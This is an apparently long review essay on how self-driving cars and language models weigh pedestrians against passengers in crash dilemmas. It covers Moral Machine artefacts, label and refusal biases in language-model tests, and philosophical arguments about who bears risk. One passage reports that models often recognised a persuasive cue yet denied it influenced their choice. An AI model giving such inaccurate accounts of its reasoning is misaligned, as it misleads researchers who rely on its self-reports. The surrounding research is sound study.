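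If a reward model responds to an irrelevant feature, developers can train it to ignore that feature. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds pairs of answers that differ only in irrelevant ways and labels them as ties. In a Bradley–Terry model, a tie pulls the two scores together. A developer could label two crashes as a tie if they differ only in whether the car is red or blue. The developer could also do this for two crashes that differ only in whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, but that would remove a preference for pedestrians whether or not the raters held it. The developer therefore has to decide first whether the difference is irrelevant.

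Any part of the training could have caused the loss of the left swerve. The researchers can look for the cause by retraining the policy, changing one part at a time.

- New random starting points, same feedback: if some runs lose the left swerve and others lose the right swerve or nothing, the loss was an accident of training. If every run lost one of the three actions by pure chance, five new runs would all lose the left swerve only once in 243 attempts. That result would point to the feedback, the scenarios or the reward model.
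- Balanced labels: with each action correct in a third of the scenarios, losing any one of them would limit accuracy to 67%, and always choosing the same action would score only 33%. If the left swerve came back, the imbalance had contributed to its loss after all.
- More raters: if policies trained on different pairs of raters keep the left swerve, its loss was specific to the original pair or to that run. If large groups of raters produce the same loss, a shared preference becomes more likely, provided that the mirror test shows a reason such as oncoming traffic.
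- Simulated raters who always follow the codebook: this keeps the reward model but removes human bias. If the policy still never swerves left, the raters cannot be to blame. If its accuracy rises to about 90%, the case against the raters becomes much stronger.

The last experiment would be the most informative because it separates the two things the researchers removed together. All of these retraining runs would take little compute by machine learning standards, since the policy is a small network that makes one decision per scenario.

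### Protection that designers write into the reward

The codebook's label shows that a priority for pedestrians can come from the designers. Other driving researchers openly put such priorities into the reward. A matched-pair test may give the same result for a designed priority and a learned one, though the two need different justifications. Designers can defend a number they chose by giving reasons for it, but if they say the public chose it, they need evidence about the public.

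Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained a policy in a simulator with recordings of real traffic. The policy loses 15 points for a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist and 10 points for a collision with another vehicle. The reward function shows that the designers set this priority, and a survey could not confirm or refute that.

However, rewards with different priorities can produce similar behaviour. Li and Okhrin tested several policies on 75 new traffic scenes and estimated the risk to other road users by multiplying the probability of a collision by its severity. With collision penalties and the usual rewards for driving well, the risk was 0.398. Adding a penalty for risk to all road users lowered it to 0.158. Adding a penalty only for risk to the car itself lowered it almost as much, to 0.164, because a car that avoids danger to itself also tends to keep away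 from others. An observer who saw only the driving could easily mistake a policy trained to protect only the car for one trained to protect all road users.

A policy can also protect pedestrians without giving them priority. Li and Okhrin treat all road users equally in the cost for risk, but their estimate of harm depends on how much a collision changes each party's speed. When a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian undergoes about 95% of the total change. A policy that gives equal weight to equal harm will take more care around pedestrians because a collision harms them more. Testing whether it also favours them for being on foot requires comparing passengers and pedestrians who face the same harm, as the Moral Machine does by having everyone in the group that is not spared die.

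Asodia, Sharifi and Fallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enhancement Using Vector Semantic Representation and Symbolic Reasoning*, write part of the priority as plain-language rules. The rules increase the weight of the safety reward when a pedestrian is on the road ahead or on a crosswalk, or when another vehicle blocks the view of a crosswalk. That reward penalises driving fast near a pedestrian but has no term for injuries to passengers. This omission is reasonable because the policy controls only the accelerator and the brake, so it cannot make the car swerve into anything.

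Asodia and colleagues also give pedestrians on the road a weight of 1.0 and cars a weight of 0.5. These weights determine how prominently each object appears in the scene description that the policy receives. A reader who took them as the relative value of lives would infer a priority that the designers never stated. The weights in a model of human choices can be misread in the same way.

When a reward has both designed and learned parts, researchers can remove one part and retrain the policy. In *DriveVLM-RL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) did this with a reward that includes danger assessments from a model that interprets images and text. They removed all collision penalties and let the simulation continue after the car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. They compared their policy with two others retrained in the same way, and repeated each run three times. The table gives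 averages and standard deviations across runs.

| Remaining reward | Recent episodes with such a collision | Such collisions during training |
|---|---|---|
| Danger assessments based on several images | 27% ± 3 | 476 ± 176 |
| Comparison of one image with fixed descriptions | 34% ± 5 | 608 ± 35 |
| Hand-written reward for smooth driving | 33% ± 9 | 556 ± 11 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the danger assessments protect vulnerable road users even without a penalty. The averages support this, but the first policy's collision total varied too much between runs for three runs to justify confidence. The researchers also did not count collisions with vulnerable road users separately in runs with the penalty, so the experiment cannot show how much protection the penalty adds.

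The policy in the second row was the best of the three at avoiding other vehicles, but it hit the most pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the fixed descriptions, which were about car accidents. If they are right, the wording of the goal unintentionally led the policy to protect vehicles better than pedestrians.

The same kind of experiment would help with the Ethical Decision Head. Mbrice and colleagues trained one policy on the combined reward and another without the reward learned from the raters, but none on that learned reward alone. If a policy trained only on the learned reward swerved left when the raters preferred it, the problem would lie in how the two rewards combine. If it still never swerved left, the researchers could look for the cause in the raters' comparisons, the reward model or PPO.

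## Priorities measured in language models

The Ethical Decision Head learned from raters' comparisons of crashes. Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, acquire their priorities less directly. Developers train them to predict text that people wrote, then on human ratings of their answers. Most models give an answer when a prompt describes a car accident and asks for a choice, so researchers have put the Moral Machine's dilemmas to them and calculated the same nine AMCEs.

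Language models are convenient for studying artefacts because researchers can repeat a dilemma thousands of times with different labels, a different order or an extra sentence, and the model has no memory of its earlier answers.

### The Moral Machine as text

The method comes from *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023; published in a journal in February 2024). Takemoto rebuilt the Moral Machine website's scenario generator, produced 50,000 scenarios and described each in words, with the two outcomes labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2". He asked each model to choose the better case for autonomous driving, but gave GPT-4 only 10,000 scenarios because of the cost.

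| Model | Usable answers | Preference between passengers and pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | pedestrians, more strongly than people |
| GPT-4 | 95% | pedestrians, more strongly than people |
| PaLM 2 | nearly 100% | pedestrians, one of its three strongest preferences |
| Llama 2 (smallest version) | 80% | passengers, one of its three strongest preferences |

Most of the models, like people, favoured saving humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, but PaLM 2 slightly favoured smaller groups. When Takemoto prompted it for reasons, its output often cited fewer deaths, even where it had chosen to sacrifice the larger group. It also gave this reason when the groups were equal in size.

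*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Zaim bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) extended the test to 52 models. Newer versions of a model were not reliably closer to human preferences. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, the effect of being on foot went from about −0.7 in one version to about +0.7 in another, compared with 0.10 for people. In a direct choice between passengers and pedestrians, one version would spare the passengers 85% of the time and the other 15%. It seems unlikely that an update reversed a firm ethical priority.

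### Larger models are closer to the human averages

The January 2026 study *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* covers 75 configurations, counting a model with and without extended reasoning as two. They range from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Most answered 10,000 scenarios, and those that reason at length before answering got 5,000. If $m_k$ is a model's effect for dimension $k$ and $h_k$ the human one, the distance between them is

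$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{9} (m_k - h_k)^2}$$

The distance between models and people falls by about 21% for each tenfold increase in model size. Models that reason at length are closer to people, especially among small models. Release date made no difference after controlling for size, but 95% of the models were released in 2024 or 2025, which leaves little time for a trend to show.

The simplest of the study's fitted equations that allow for differences between model families is $\log_{10} D = 0.142 - 0.096 \log_{10} S$, with the size $S$ in billions of parameters. It gives these typical distances:

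| Parameters | Typical distance from people |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.39 |
| 10 billion | 1.11 |
| 100 billion | 0.89 |
| 1,000 billion | 0.71 |

A program that tossed a coin in every dilemma would have nine effects of zero, which puts it at a distance of 1.07 from the published human values. By this equation, a typical model needs about 16 billion parameters to come closer to those values than this program. Much of the improvement with size could therefore come from small models losing preferences that people don't share, before larger models acquire human preferences.

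The article discusses the total distance, not the separate effects, so the trend does not show that larger models agree better with people about pedestrians. That preference also hardly affects the distance. If a model at a distance of 0.70 matched the human effect of 0.10 exactly and then stopped distinguishing between passengers and pedestrians, its distance would rise only to 0.71.

### Labels that decide the answer

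Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated Takemoto's test of Llama 2 and got almost identical results. They then changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" without changing the scenarios. The model nearly always answered "(B)" or declined to choose, and almost all of its nine preferences reversed.

If each group appears equally often under each label, a model that always picks the same label should show no preference between groups. Oh and Demberg found that Takemoto's generator did not balance the labels this way. For traits such as age and gender, about three quarters of the cases put the same side under the same label. In all 24,831 dilemmas between passengers and pedestrians, the pedestrians had one label and the passengers had the other.

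This makes the pedestrian effect the most vulnerable to a preference for a label. If a model picks "Case 1" with probability $q$ whatever the scenario contains, the measured effect of being on foot has the size

$$|2q - 1|$$

A model that ignored the people involved and picked one label 55% of the time would get an effect of 0.10 in one direction or the other, which could match the human value exactly. For a trait that matched the same label only three-quarters of the time, the same bias would produce an effect of about 0.05.

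Oh and Demberg rebuilt the generator so that each group appeared equally often under each label, and tested more models. GPT-4 still chose "Case 2" in 59% of the dilemmas and "Case 1" in 33%, giving no usable answer in the rest. That imbalance alone would produce a pedestrian effect of 0.29 with the original generator, but it cancels out with the balanced one. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the largest Llama model tested (70 billion parameters) still showed fairly consistent preferences on several dimensions, but many of these differed substantially from those Takemoto had reported.

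They also tested four models from the Llama and Mistral families with sixteen versions of the prompt. The large Llama model changed about 11% of its answers when only the punctuation between the instructions and the scenarios changed, 19% when the two scenarios swapped places, and 37% when the labels swapped. Only 12.6% of its answers were the same in all sixteen versions, and for the smaller models the figure was 1.3% or less. The settings made the answers partly random, so some would have changed even with an identical prompt, but randomness doesn't explain why swapping the labels changed three times as many answers as changing the punctuation.

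These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may depend less on labels, but the problem could still affect the newer results. The scaling study refers readers to Takemoto's original study for details of its scenarios and does not mention balancing the labels. If it used the original generator, a model that always picked the same label would have effects of plus or minus 1 both for being on foot and for swerving, and so would be at least 1.3 away from people. Among Oh and Demberg's models, two versions of the smaller OLMo chose "Case 2" in 99% and 96% of the balanced dilemmas, while the large Llama model split its choices 46 to 53. Larger models could therefore be closer to people partly because they follow the labels less.

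### Refusals drop out of the average

Some models decline to choose. Takemoto left out a larger version of Llama 2 because it gave almost no usable answers. Oh and Demberg had to discard replies that typically said the model could not choose because people would die in both cases. They regard this as a good response in principle, but the AMCE cannot include it. To prevent such replies, one of their prompts told the model never to start its response with "I". When ChatGPT or Claude refused, the 2026 study *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* used a standard follow-up that asked the model to pick one of the available options.

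Discarding refusals can make a rarely expressed preference look strong. Suppose a model faces 100 dilemmas between equal groups. It declines to choose in 90, spares the pedestrians in eight and spares the passengers in two. The effect is 0.60 if the analyst discards the refusals, but 0.06 if the analyst counts each refusal as treating both groups equally. Discarding them keeps the side that the model picks but hides that it usually picks neither, as Bigman and Gray's forced choice did with people.

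### Inaction, "no" and the language of the question

Yes-or-no questions introduce another artefact. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models answered more altruistically than people did when self-interest conflicted with the common good. In the moral dilemmas, the models showed a stronger omission bias than people did, usually endorsing inaction.

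A second study with 490 people found the same omission bias and also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", while the human participants did not. Rewording the question could change the decision even though the physical action stayed the same. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, both biases also appeared in the models' answers to more naturalistic dilemmas.

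Researchers can separate the two biases by asking each question both ways. Suppose a model answers "no" 80% of the time to "Should the car swerve?" and 60% of the time to "Should the car stay on course?" The car swerves in 20% of cases under the first wording and 60% under the second. The average of 40% is a moderate preference for staying on course, and the bias towards "no" shifts the result by 20 percentage points in a direction that depends on the wording. A developer who used only one wording would get a car that either rarely swerves or usually does.

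*Language model alignment in multilingual trolley problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) compared models' choices with human preferences in many languages and found that agreement also varied significantly with the language of the prompt. This variation need not be an artefact, since a model that has learned from Japanese texts might reflect the views of Japanese speakers when it answers in Japanese. But a car's manufacturer would then have to decide which language the software uses when it chooses whom to save, and passengers would not expect that setting to affect the choice.

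### Pushing a model in both directions

Ordinary tests measure a model's choices without any context, while real prompts often contain requests, opinions and examples. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such context in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*. In their main task, a model chose which of two groups to save from death. The groups had one to ten members and differed in gender, age, wealth, nationality or handedness. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, which removes the artefact in Takemoto's generator.

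The researchers ran each comparison with no cue, with a cue favouring one group, and with the same cue favouring the other. One cue was "I personally would prefer to save" followed by the name of a group. Another referred to a survey, and a third gave three examples in which the smaller group was saved. They tested five model families, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. They repeated the procedure with BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, and DailyDilemmas, a collection of everyday conflicts.

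| Result | Whom to save | BBQ | DailyDilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift caused by a cue (percentage points) | 15.0 | 17.7 | 12.3 |
| Average change on repeating the test without a cue (percentage points) | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Neutral cases in which one direction was easier | 44% | 39% | 9% |
| Significant effects that went against the cue | 18% | 11% | 0.2% |

The third row covers cases where the model split its choices about evenly without a cue. Blandfort and colleagues compared the two directions by measuring each shift in log-odds, the same scale as Bradley–Terry weights. Suppose a model saves the young 50% of the time. A cue for the young raises this to 70%, a shift of 0.85, while the same cue for the old raises the rate of saving the old to only 55%, a shift of 0.20. The model would look impartial in a matched-pair test without context, even though it is much easier to push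 towards the young.

Some cues had the opposite of their intended effect. When DeepSeek chose between five young people and six old ones, it normally saved the larger group. It saved the young in five of eight attempts when the cue favoured them, and in six of eight when the cue favoured the old. This example is only an illustration because there were so few attempts. However, for GPT-5.2 without reasoning, 75% of the significant effects in the main task went against the cue. Reasoning weakened the effect of emotional appeals and personal preferences but strengthened the effect of examples.

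Blandfort and colleagues then asked the models whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence them. In 78% of the trials with significant backfires, the model identified the cue but denied that it had affected the choice. DeepSeek was an exception and usually acknowledged the effect in its few backfires. Because a model's account may not describe what influenced its choice, it is a poor substitute for the test of endorsement that researchers can use with people.

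None of these comparisons involved passengers and pedestrians, but they show that the pedestrian effect in human choices, a split of 55 to 45, is small compared with the influence of an average cue.

### Two options or four

Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, tested how models respond to moral dilemmas when they have more than two options. They collected 307 dilemmas, about half adapted from film plots and half about decisions that an AI system might face. Each had two original options, to which the researchers added a compromise, which keeps part of what each side wants, and a reframed option, which changes the terms of the conflict. Fifteen models answered both the two-option and the four-option versions, with the options in random order.

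For comparison, the researchers recruited 31 people aged 19 to 34, most of them women. Different people answered the two versions, so the study cannot show how any individual's choice changed. Five people judged each dilemma, giving 1,535 answers to the four-option version alone. The human percentages may therefore largely reflect the tastes of a small group.

These participants chose an added option about 61% of the time, and the models about 60%. The totals are similar, but the choices behind them differed greatly. Humans wrote the added options for 164 of the dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143.

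| Who chose | Options written by people | Options written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 60% | 62% |
| Average of 15 models | 41% | 82% |

The models may favour the writing style of language models. Choi and colleagues caution that the two sets contained different dilemmas, so the GPT-5 options may also have suited their dilemmas better. But the human participants chose the added options about equally often in both sets.

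The prompt also encouraged compromise by asking which option was ethical, feasible and helpful in resolving the conflict. When the researchers removed these criteria, all 12 models they retested chose the added options less often. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share fell from 66% to 53%, which is still a majority, so the wording does not explain the whole result.

Choi and colleagues also report that models agree with people more closely about the added options than about the original ones. When the human majority chose an added option, the models also did so in 65% to 69% of cases. But the models chose an added option in about 60% of all cases, so most of that agreement would occur even if their choices were unrelated to people's.

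The results apply only loosely to crashes. In the dilemmas based on films, people and models rarely chose the added options when safety was at stake. A car about to hit someone also has no time to negotiate. The closest equivalent to a compromise would be a random draw between equal groups, which a test of language models could easily offer.

### Values in the model or answers to a forced question

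Some researchers read these results as evidence of values inside the models. On this view, training on human text and ratings gives a model a stable ordering of what matters, and the dilemmas reveal it. This explains why most models save humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, why larger models are more consistent, and why some preferences remain after researchers balance the labels. It also fits a result from Lu and colleagues, who trained two versions of GPT-4o on economic games such as the prisoner's dilemma, and not on car accidents. The two versions gave different answers about buying self-driving cars, so something they learned from the games must have carried over.

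The other reading is that a forced question produces an answer even where the model has no stable preference. The model must give one of two labels, and if the people in the scenario do not determine which, the position of an option, the word "no" or an irrelevant sentence will. This explains why new labels reversed Llama 2's preferences, why models often decline to answer when they can, and why many choose a third option when there is one. It could also explain the reversal in Gemini 1.5 Flash. If Zaim bin Ahmad and Takemoto used the original generator, the reversal would require only that one version favoured "Case 1" and the other "Case 2".

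Asymmetry under pressure fits either view, since it could reflect a weak value that the ordinary test is too coarse to detect or a habit of reacting differently to certain words. Backfires, in which a cue moves a model the opposite way, are harder to explain, because a model with a stable value should resist the cue and a model with no preference should follow it. Training models to resist manipulation might cause backfires, in which case they would reflect how models handle pressure rather than whom they value.

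The same model can have some priorities that are ethical and others that are artefacts of the survey design. A preference for saving five people over one may survive every change of wording, while the choice between passengers and pedestrians depends on the label. The evidence so far suggests that the pedestrian preference is an artefact of forcing the model to choose, because its direction differs between models, and even between versions of one model, and the most common method could not separate it from the effect of the labels. To change that assessment, researchers would have to find that a model still favours the same group when they show each dilemma in both orders and with both sets of labels, and allow the model to decline or draw at random.

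Agreement with the human averages cannot replace such a test, because the models' training text probably includes news reports and articles about the Moral Machine. The scaling study argues that its scenarios are too numerous for a model to have memorised them. But a model could have learned that people prefer to save the young from a one-sentence summary of the main results, without seeing any of the scenarios.

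The text versions also keep parts of the original design, such as the crossing and the concrete barrier. If these details influenced the human answers, they may have the same effect on a model that has learned from human writing. The model and the respondents would then agree because they share an artefact. The drawings cannot have affected a model that reads only text, so agreement counts against an explanation that depends on them.

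The distance measure can even penalise a model for doing what people say they want. More than 90% of the respondents in Bigman and Gray's surveys wanted cars to ignore gender, and the German rules forbid distinctions by any personal feature. A model that ignored age, gender, fitness and social status but matched the human averages on the other five dimensions would have a distance from people of 0.63, hardly better than the 0.71 of a typical model with 1,000 billion parameters. To move closer to the human averages, it would have to start favouring executives over homeless people.

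## When a stable preference counts as a moral priority

Suppose researchers have removed every artefact they can think of, and people still want cars to favour pedestrians. The preference holds in a representative sample, with balanced scenarios and the option of leaving the outcome to a random draw, and respondents endorse it again a year later. A developer who trains a policy on their answers can truthfully say that the public holds this priority, but needs a further argument to show that cars ought to follow it.

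### From popularity to permission

Awad and colleagues' strongest results were the preferences for sparing humans, more lives and the young. They called these three, but not the preference for sparing pedestrians, "building blocks" for discussing machine ethics, and added that policymakers might not endorse them.

In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) argue that strength is a poor way to select preferences. The ranking varies by region. In the Southern cluster, the preference for saving high-status people was nearly as strong as the preference for saving the young. More importantly, some preferences should not count however strong they are. Smaller studies have found that many people would save compatriots before foreigners, and that some discriminate by race, class or disability.

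The philosopher John Harris rejects the inference that a policy is permissible because it is popular. In *The Immoral Machine* (2019), he attributes a four-step argument to the Moral Machine's researchers. They find out what "public morality" prefers. They then claim popular acceptance for the result and assure buyers and manufacturers that the cars contain the best solutions. They treat the citizens' agreement as a moral licence, and the licence as permission to spare or condemn people outside the car to save its occupants. Harris argues that the experiment fails at every step. The last step fits the data badly, since the average visitor slightly favoured the people outside. But the objection to the licence applies whichever group the public favours, because if a majority cannot authorise a car to kill pedestrians, it cannot authorise one to kill passengers either.

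In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) criticises researchers' assumptions about what they are measuring. A benchmark scores a system by how often its outputs match the labels in a dataset. In image classification, someone can check whether a photograph labelled "cat" shows a cat. In a benchmark made from the Moral Machine, the labels are respondents' choices, so survey data stand in for moral facts. If the industry adopted such a benchmark, a company could call its car ethical for agreeing with the average respondent.

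LaCroix also considers this a misuse of dilemmas. Philosophers design them to have no clear answer, then vary the details to see which changes alter people's reactions. Philippa Foot, who introduced the trolley problem in 1967, used it in a discussion of abortion. Such a case can establish at most that if people react in a certain way, a certain principle explains why.

Someone who believes there are no moral facts could reply that social acceptance is the closest thing to ethics that anyone can measure. LaCroix accepts this but thinks the problem is that researchers often present acceptance as something more. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* is less open to this criticism because it is about collective consent, which can make a policy legitimate without making it right. However, no country actually consented, because the approvals came from fitted weights.

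*Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) argues that moral priorities do not follow logically from preferences alone. "Values" can mean what people prefer or principles that someone can defend with reasons, and observation reveals only people's preferences. Most people would spare the pedestrians, but this does not imply that a car ought to, unless one adds a premise such as "machines ought to have our values". An earlier version of the paper, *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019), rejects that premise because people often behave badly. A developer could filter out the bad behaviour, but would need a principle to decide what to filter. The earlier version treats the Moral Machine's omission of race as an ethical choice of this kind, and concludes that the data are neither a full record of the culture's preferences nor an ethically tested set of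 values.

### Two ways to bring in principles

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson argue that moral judgments must rest on principles, and that learned values only supply facts. In one of their examples, a car pulls out of a side street without waiting for a gap in the traffic. In some countries drivers expect this and make room, but elsewhere it causes accidents. Local drivers' opinions matter here because they affect what will happen on the road. A survey can establish whether they will make room, and the principle of maximising expected well-being then determines whether the car may pull out.

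Kim, Hooker and Donaldson also discuss a pedestrian who runs in front of a car while another car follows closely. Their autonomy principle forbids a plan that one must believe to be incompatible with other people's ethical plans, unless those people have given informed consent. Braking might cause a rear-end collision, but failing to brake is certain to kill or seriously injure the pedestrian. They conclude that the car must brake, and that surveys have little or nothing to add.

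The principle treats risk crudely, because braking satisfies it even if a collision is likely, as long as the driver can believe that it might not happen. In the Moral Machine, where every predicted death is certain, both options would violate someone's autonomy. Consent could be a reason to favour the pedestrians, because a passenger can knowingly accept a car that protects people on foot, while the pedestrians have agreed to nothing. That reasoning does not cover a child in the back seat, who has not consented either.

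Savulescu and colleagues give the public a larger role. Their procedure, collective reflective equilibrium, adapts the philosopher John Rawls's method, in which a person adjusts judgements about cases and general principles until they fit together. In the collective version, policymakers begin with the public's judgements instead of their own. They discard answers that depend on wording, order or mood, make sure respondents had time to think, and check that the sample represents the population. Where possible, they compare people's answers with their behaviour. They then weigh the remaining preferences against serious ethical theories. A widespread preference should carry considerable weight in policy if several theories support it, and none if every reasonable theory rejects it.

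They do not rely on theory alone because theories conflict and rest partly on intuitions, often those of a few philosophers. Framing effects influence philosophers too, so ignoring the public could replace the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few". In a democracy, public support also counts in a policy's favour, though other reasons can outweigh it.

Savulescu and colleagues judge all nine Moral Machine preferences robust enough to pass the screening. The pedestrian preference is not robust enough, because it changed noticeably when Awad and colleagues re-weighted the American answers. If it did pass, the next step would be to assess it against three ethical theories. Kantian ethics, in the strict form discussed here, gives everyone equal standing and does not allow one person's rights to be traded for another's benefit. Utilitarianism favours whatever produces the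 most well-being in total. Contractualism favours the rule people would choose if they did not know who they would be in the accident. The first three rows of the table follow Savulescu and colleagues' discussion, and the other two apply the same theories to status and pedestrians.

| Preference | Kantian ethics | Utilitarianism | Contractualism |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lives over fewer | no, on a strict reading | yes | yes |
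| Women over men | no | no | no |
| Young over elderly | no | yes | probably, if the age gap is large |
| High status over low | no | only if it increases total well-being | no |
| Pedestrians over equally many passengers | yes, if they are uninvolved in creating the risk | depends on side effects | depends on who created the risk |

On the strict Kantian reading, a rescuer would toss a coin to decide between saving one person and saving five. Savulescu and colleagues cite a study of intensive care in which only two of 109 participants did so, and they favour the public's view and the other two theories over the Kantian one.

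The theories are less help in choosing between passengers and pedestrians. If people did not know whether they would be in the car or on the crossing, any rule for equal groups would give them the same 50% chance of survival. A utilitarian would count the same number of deaths either way and look at the consequences for everyone else. In an earlier survey by the Moral Machine's researchers, people rated their willingness to buy a car that protects them and their families at 50 out of 100, compared with 19 for one that would sacrifice them. Suppose self-driving cars prevent 1,000 deaths a year, and ten crashes a year force a choice between one passenger and one pedestrian. Favouring the pedestrian changes who dies in those ten crashes but not how many. If the rule put off 2% of buyers, about 20 more people would die each year.

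Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready method for dealing with a widespread intuition that some ethical theories support and others reject. But they point out that the Moral Machine study did not report how responsibility for a risk should count, which the case for favouring pedestrians largely depends on.

### Who created the risk

The philosopher Antti Kauppinen (2020), in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, argues that cars should shift risk from bystanders to users when other things are equal. He accepts that numbers decide between people who are equally innocent, so a driver who must hit either one innocent person or three should hit the one. But people can lose some of their claim to protection through what they have chosen to do. His argument has four steps:

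1. Moving a heavy vehicle at speed foreseeably endangers other people, however carefully it drives.
2. People who choose to do this when they have reasonable alternatives are responsible for the risk.
3. If the risk turns into harm that someone must bear, it is unfair for all of it to fall on a person who did not create it.
4. Choosing to travel in a self-driving car is normally such a choice, so the car should direct the risk towards its users.

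The argument builds on Jeff McMahan's work on self-defence. In his best-known example, a careful driver's well-maintained car goes out of control through freak circumstances and heads for a pedestrian, who can save herself only by blowing it up. McMahan holds that she may do so because the driver, though blameless, is the one who chose an activity that puts others at risk. Kauppinen calls such a driver liable, meaning that making him bear the harm would not wrong him.

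The German rules of 2017 contain a similar idea. They come from the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a group of 14 chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, with members from philosophy, law, the Church and the car industry. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *Guidance notes on automated driving published* (2017), describes the rules as non-binding recommendations. Rule 9 bans distinctions by personal features and prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. It ends with the principle that parties involved in generating mobility risks "must not sacrifice non-involved parties".

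This principle clearly forbids a car from swerving onto the pavement and killing a bystander to save its passengers. It is less clear whether it protects a pedestrian on a crossing, who is also taking part in traffic, or requires a car to kill its passengers to avoid someone ahead. In its explanation, the commission refuses to require drivers or users to sacrifice their own lives, and it does not automatically rank their protection below that of innocent parties. The Moral Machine's effect of 0.10 averages over both kinds of case, so Rule 9 supports at most part of it.

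The commission also doubts that anyone should program such choices at all. It describes a car on a hillside road that detects children playing ahead and could avoid them only by going over a cliff. A human driver could decide to risk his own death, but in an automated car a programmer would have made that decision for him in advance, without knowing the situation. The commission therefore concludes in Rule 8 that nobody can standardise choices between one human life and another, or program them in a way that is beyond ethical question. A developer who follows Rule 8 has reason to distrust any fixed pedestrian weight, even if the data behind it are sound.

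### Innocent passengers, reckless pedestrians and larger groups

Passengers may be innocent too, such as a child who did not choose to travel by car or a patient who has no other way to get to hospital. Kauppinen accepts that people are not responsible for the risk if their alternatives would be unreasonably burdensome, and that someone driving a heart attack victim to hospital may have a full excuse. Liability also comes in degrees. If the pedestrian in McMahan's example could save herself by diverting the car into a tree, and the driver would lose a leg while she would lose a finger, she should accept losing the finger.

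A passenger could add that switching from driving to a safer automated car has made pedestrians safer. This weakens the case for liability, but the passenger still creates more risk than someone who walks.

Sometimes the pedestrians cause the danger. In one of Kauppinen's cases, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall in front of a truck. The driver cannot brake in time and can avoid them only by steering onto the footpath, where a man named Sven is walking. Minimising deaths would mean hitting Sven. Kauppinen thinks this would be wrong, because the students recklessly created the danger while Sven had no part in it. Giving extra weight to pedestrians would not distinguish Sven from the students, since all four are on foot. The same reasoning could favour a careful passenger over the students if avoiding them would endanger the passenger.

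The Moral Machine's visitors seem to share some of this concern, since crossing legally had a larger effect on their choices than being on foot. But the colour of a traffic light is only a rough guide to responsibility, because it doesn't show whether a small child has run into the road or whether the car was going too fast. Kauppinen thinks that people, though they make mistakes, are better than AI systems at making such judgements quickly, and he sees this as a reason to restrict self-driving cars in places where they often meet human drivers and pedestrians.

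The number of lives may also matter more than who created the risk. An ordinary passenger's liability is slight, so it could plausibly decide between equal numbers of lives without justifying the deaths of five passengers to save one pedestrian. The commission rejected sacrificing one person to save several, but was divided about cases in which several lives are already under immediate threat. It accepted that programming a car to minimise victims could be justified if this reduces every road user's risk equally. Nobody knows in advance who the victims will be, so the rule is in everyone's interest, much as a vaccination programme can be even though it harms a few people.

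That defence does not extend to a priority for pedestrians, which moves risk from people who mostly walk to people who mostly travel by car. This priority has to rest on the claim that the people in the car created the risk. If that claim is right, it justifies favouring pedestrians who did nothing to cause the danger over passengers who had a reasonable alternative, but it does not justify favouring all pedestrians equally. Testers could check whether a policy makes this distinction by using pairs of scenarios that differ only in who caused the danger.

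### Social status and the origin of a preference

The measured preference for sparing high-status people is more than three times as large as the preference for sparing pedestrians, but it is much harder to defend. Many Moral Machine users moved away from it when they could set their preference on a slider. Rule 9 does not name status, but it bans distinctions based on any personal feature. People who did not know whether they would be the executive or the homeless person would have no reason to favour the executive, since each stands to lose a life.

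A utilitarian might argue for saving a doctor rather than a criminal because the doctor will help more people. LaCroix replies that it is unclear how anyone would calculate this future benefit, or for whom. The argument is weaker still for the published comparison between executives and homeless people. The higher "utility" that a fitted model assigns to the executive does not support it either. As Kim, Hooker and Donaldson explain, that number measures what respondents prefer, and they may prefer it out of prejudice. The preference for higher-status people would still be a prejudice even if every retest confirmed it.

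The reverse can happen with pedestrians. If researchers found that the drawing of the concrete barrier produced the entire effect of 0.10, Kauppinen's argument would be as strong as before, because none of its premises depends on the survey. A developer could still give pedestrians priority, but would have to defend the choice with that argument rather than by saying that the public had asked for it.

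The origin of a preference still matters when the preference is used as evidence for a moral view. Savulescu and colleagues treat a widely shared intuition as some evidence for such a view unless bias explains it. They note that the public's preference for staying on course agrees with the German commission's objection to changing course to sacrifice uninvolved people. But that preference may only reflect status quo bias, in which case the agreement doesn't support the commission's objection.

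The same caution applies to the philosophers' examples. Kauppinen's argument depends partly on readers agreeing that Ricky should not steer towards Sven. Researchers could test how widely people share that judgement, and whether it changes with the wording, by varying who caused the danger instead of who is on foot. LaCroix thinks dilemmas should be used this way, to find out which features of a case affect people's judgements and why.

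### Ordinary driving instead of crashes

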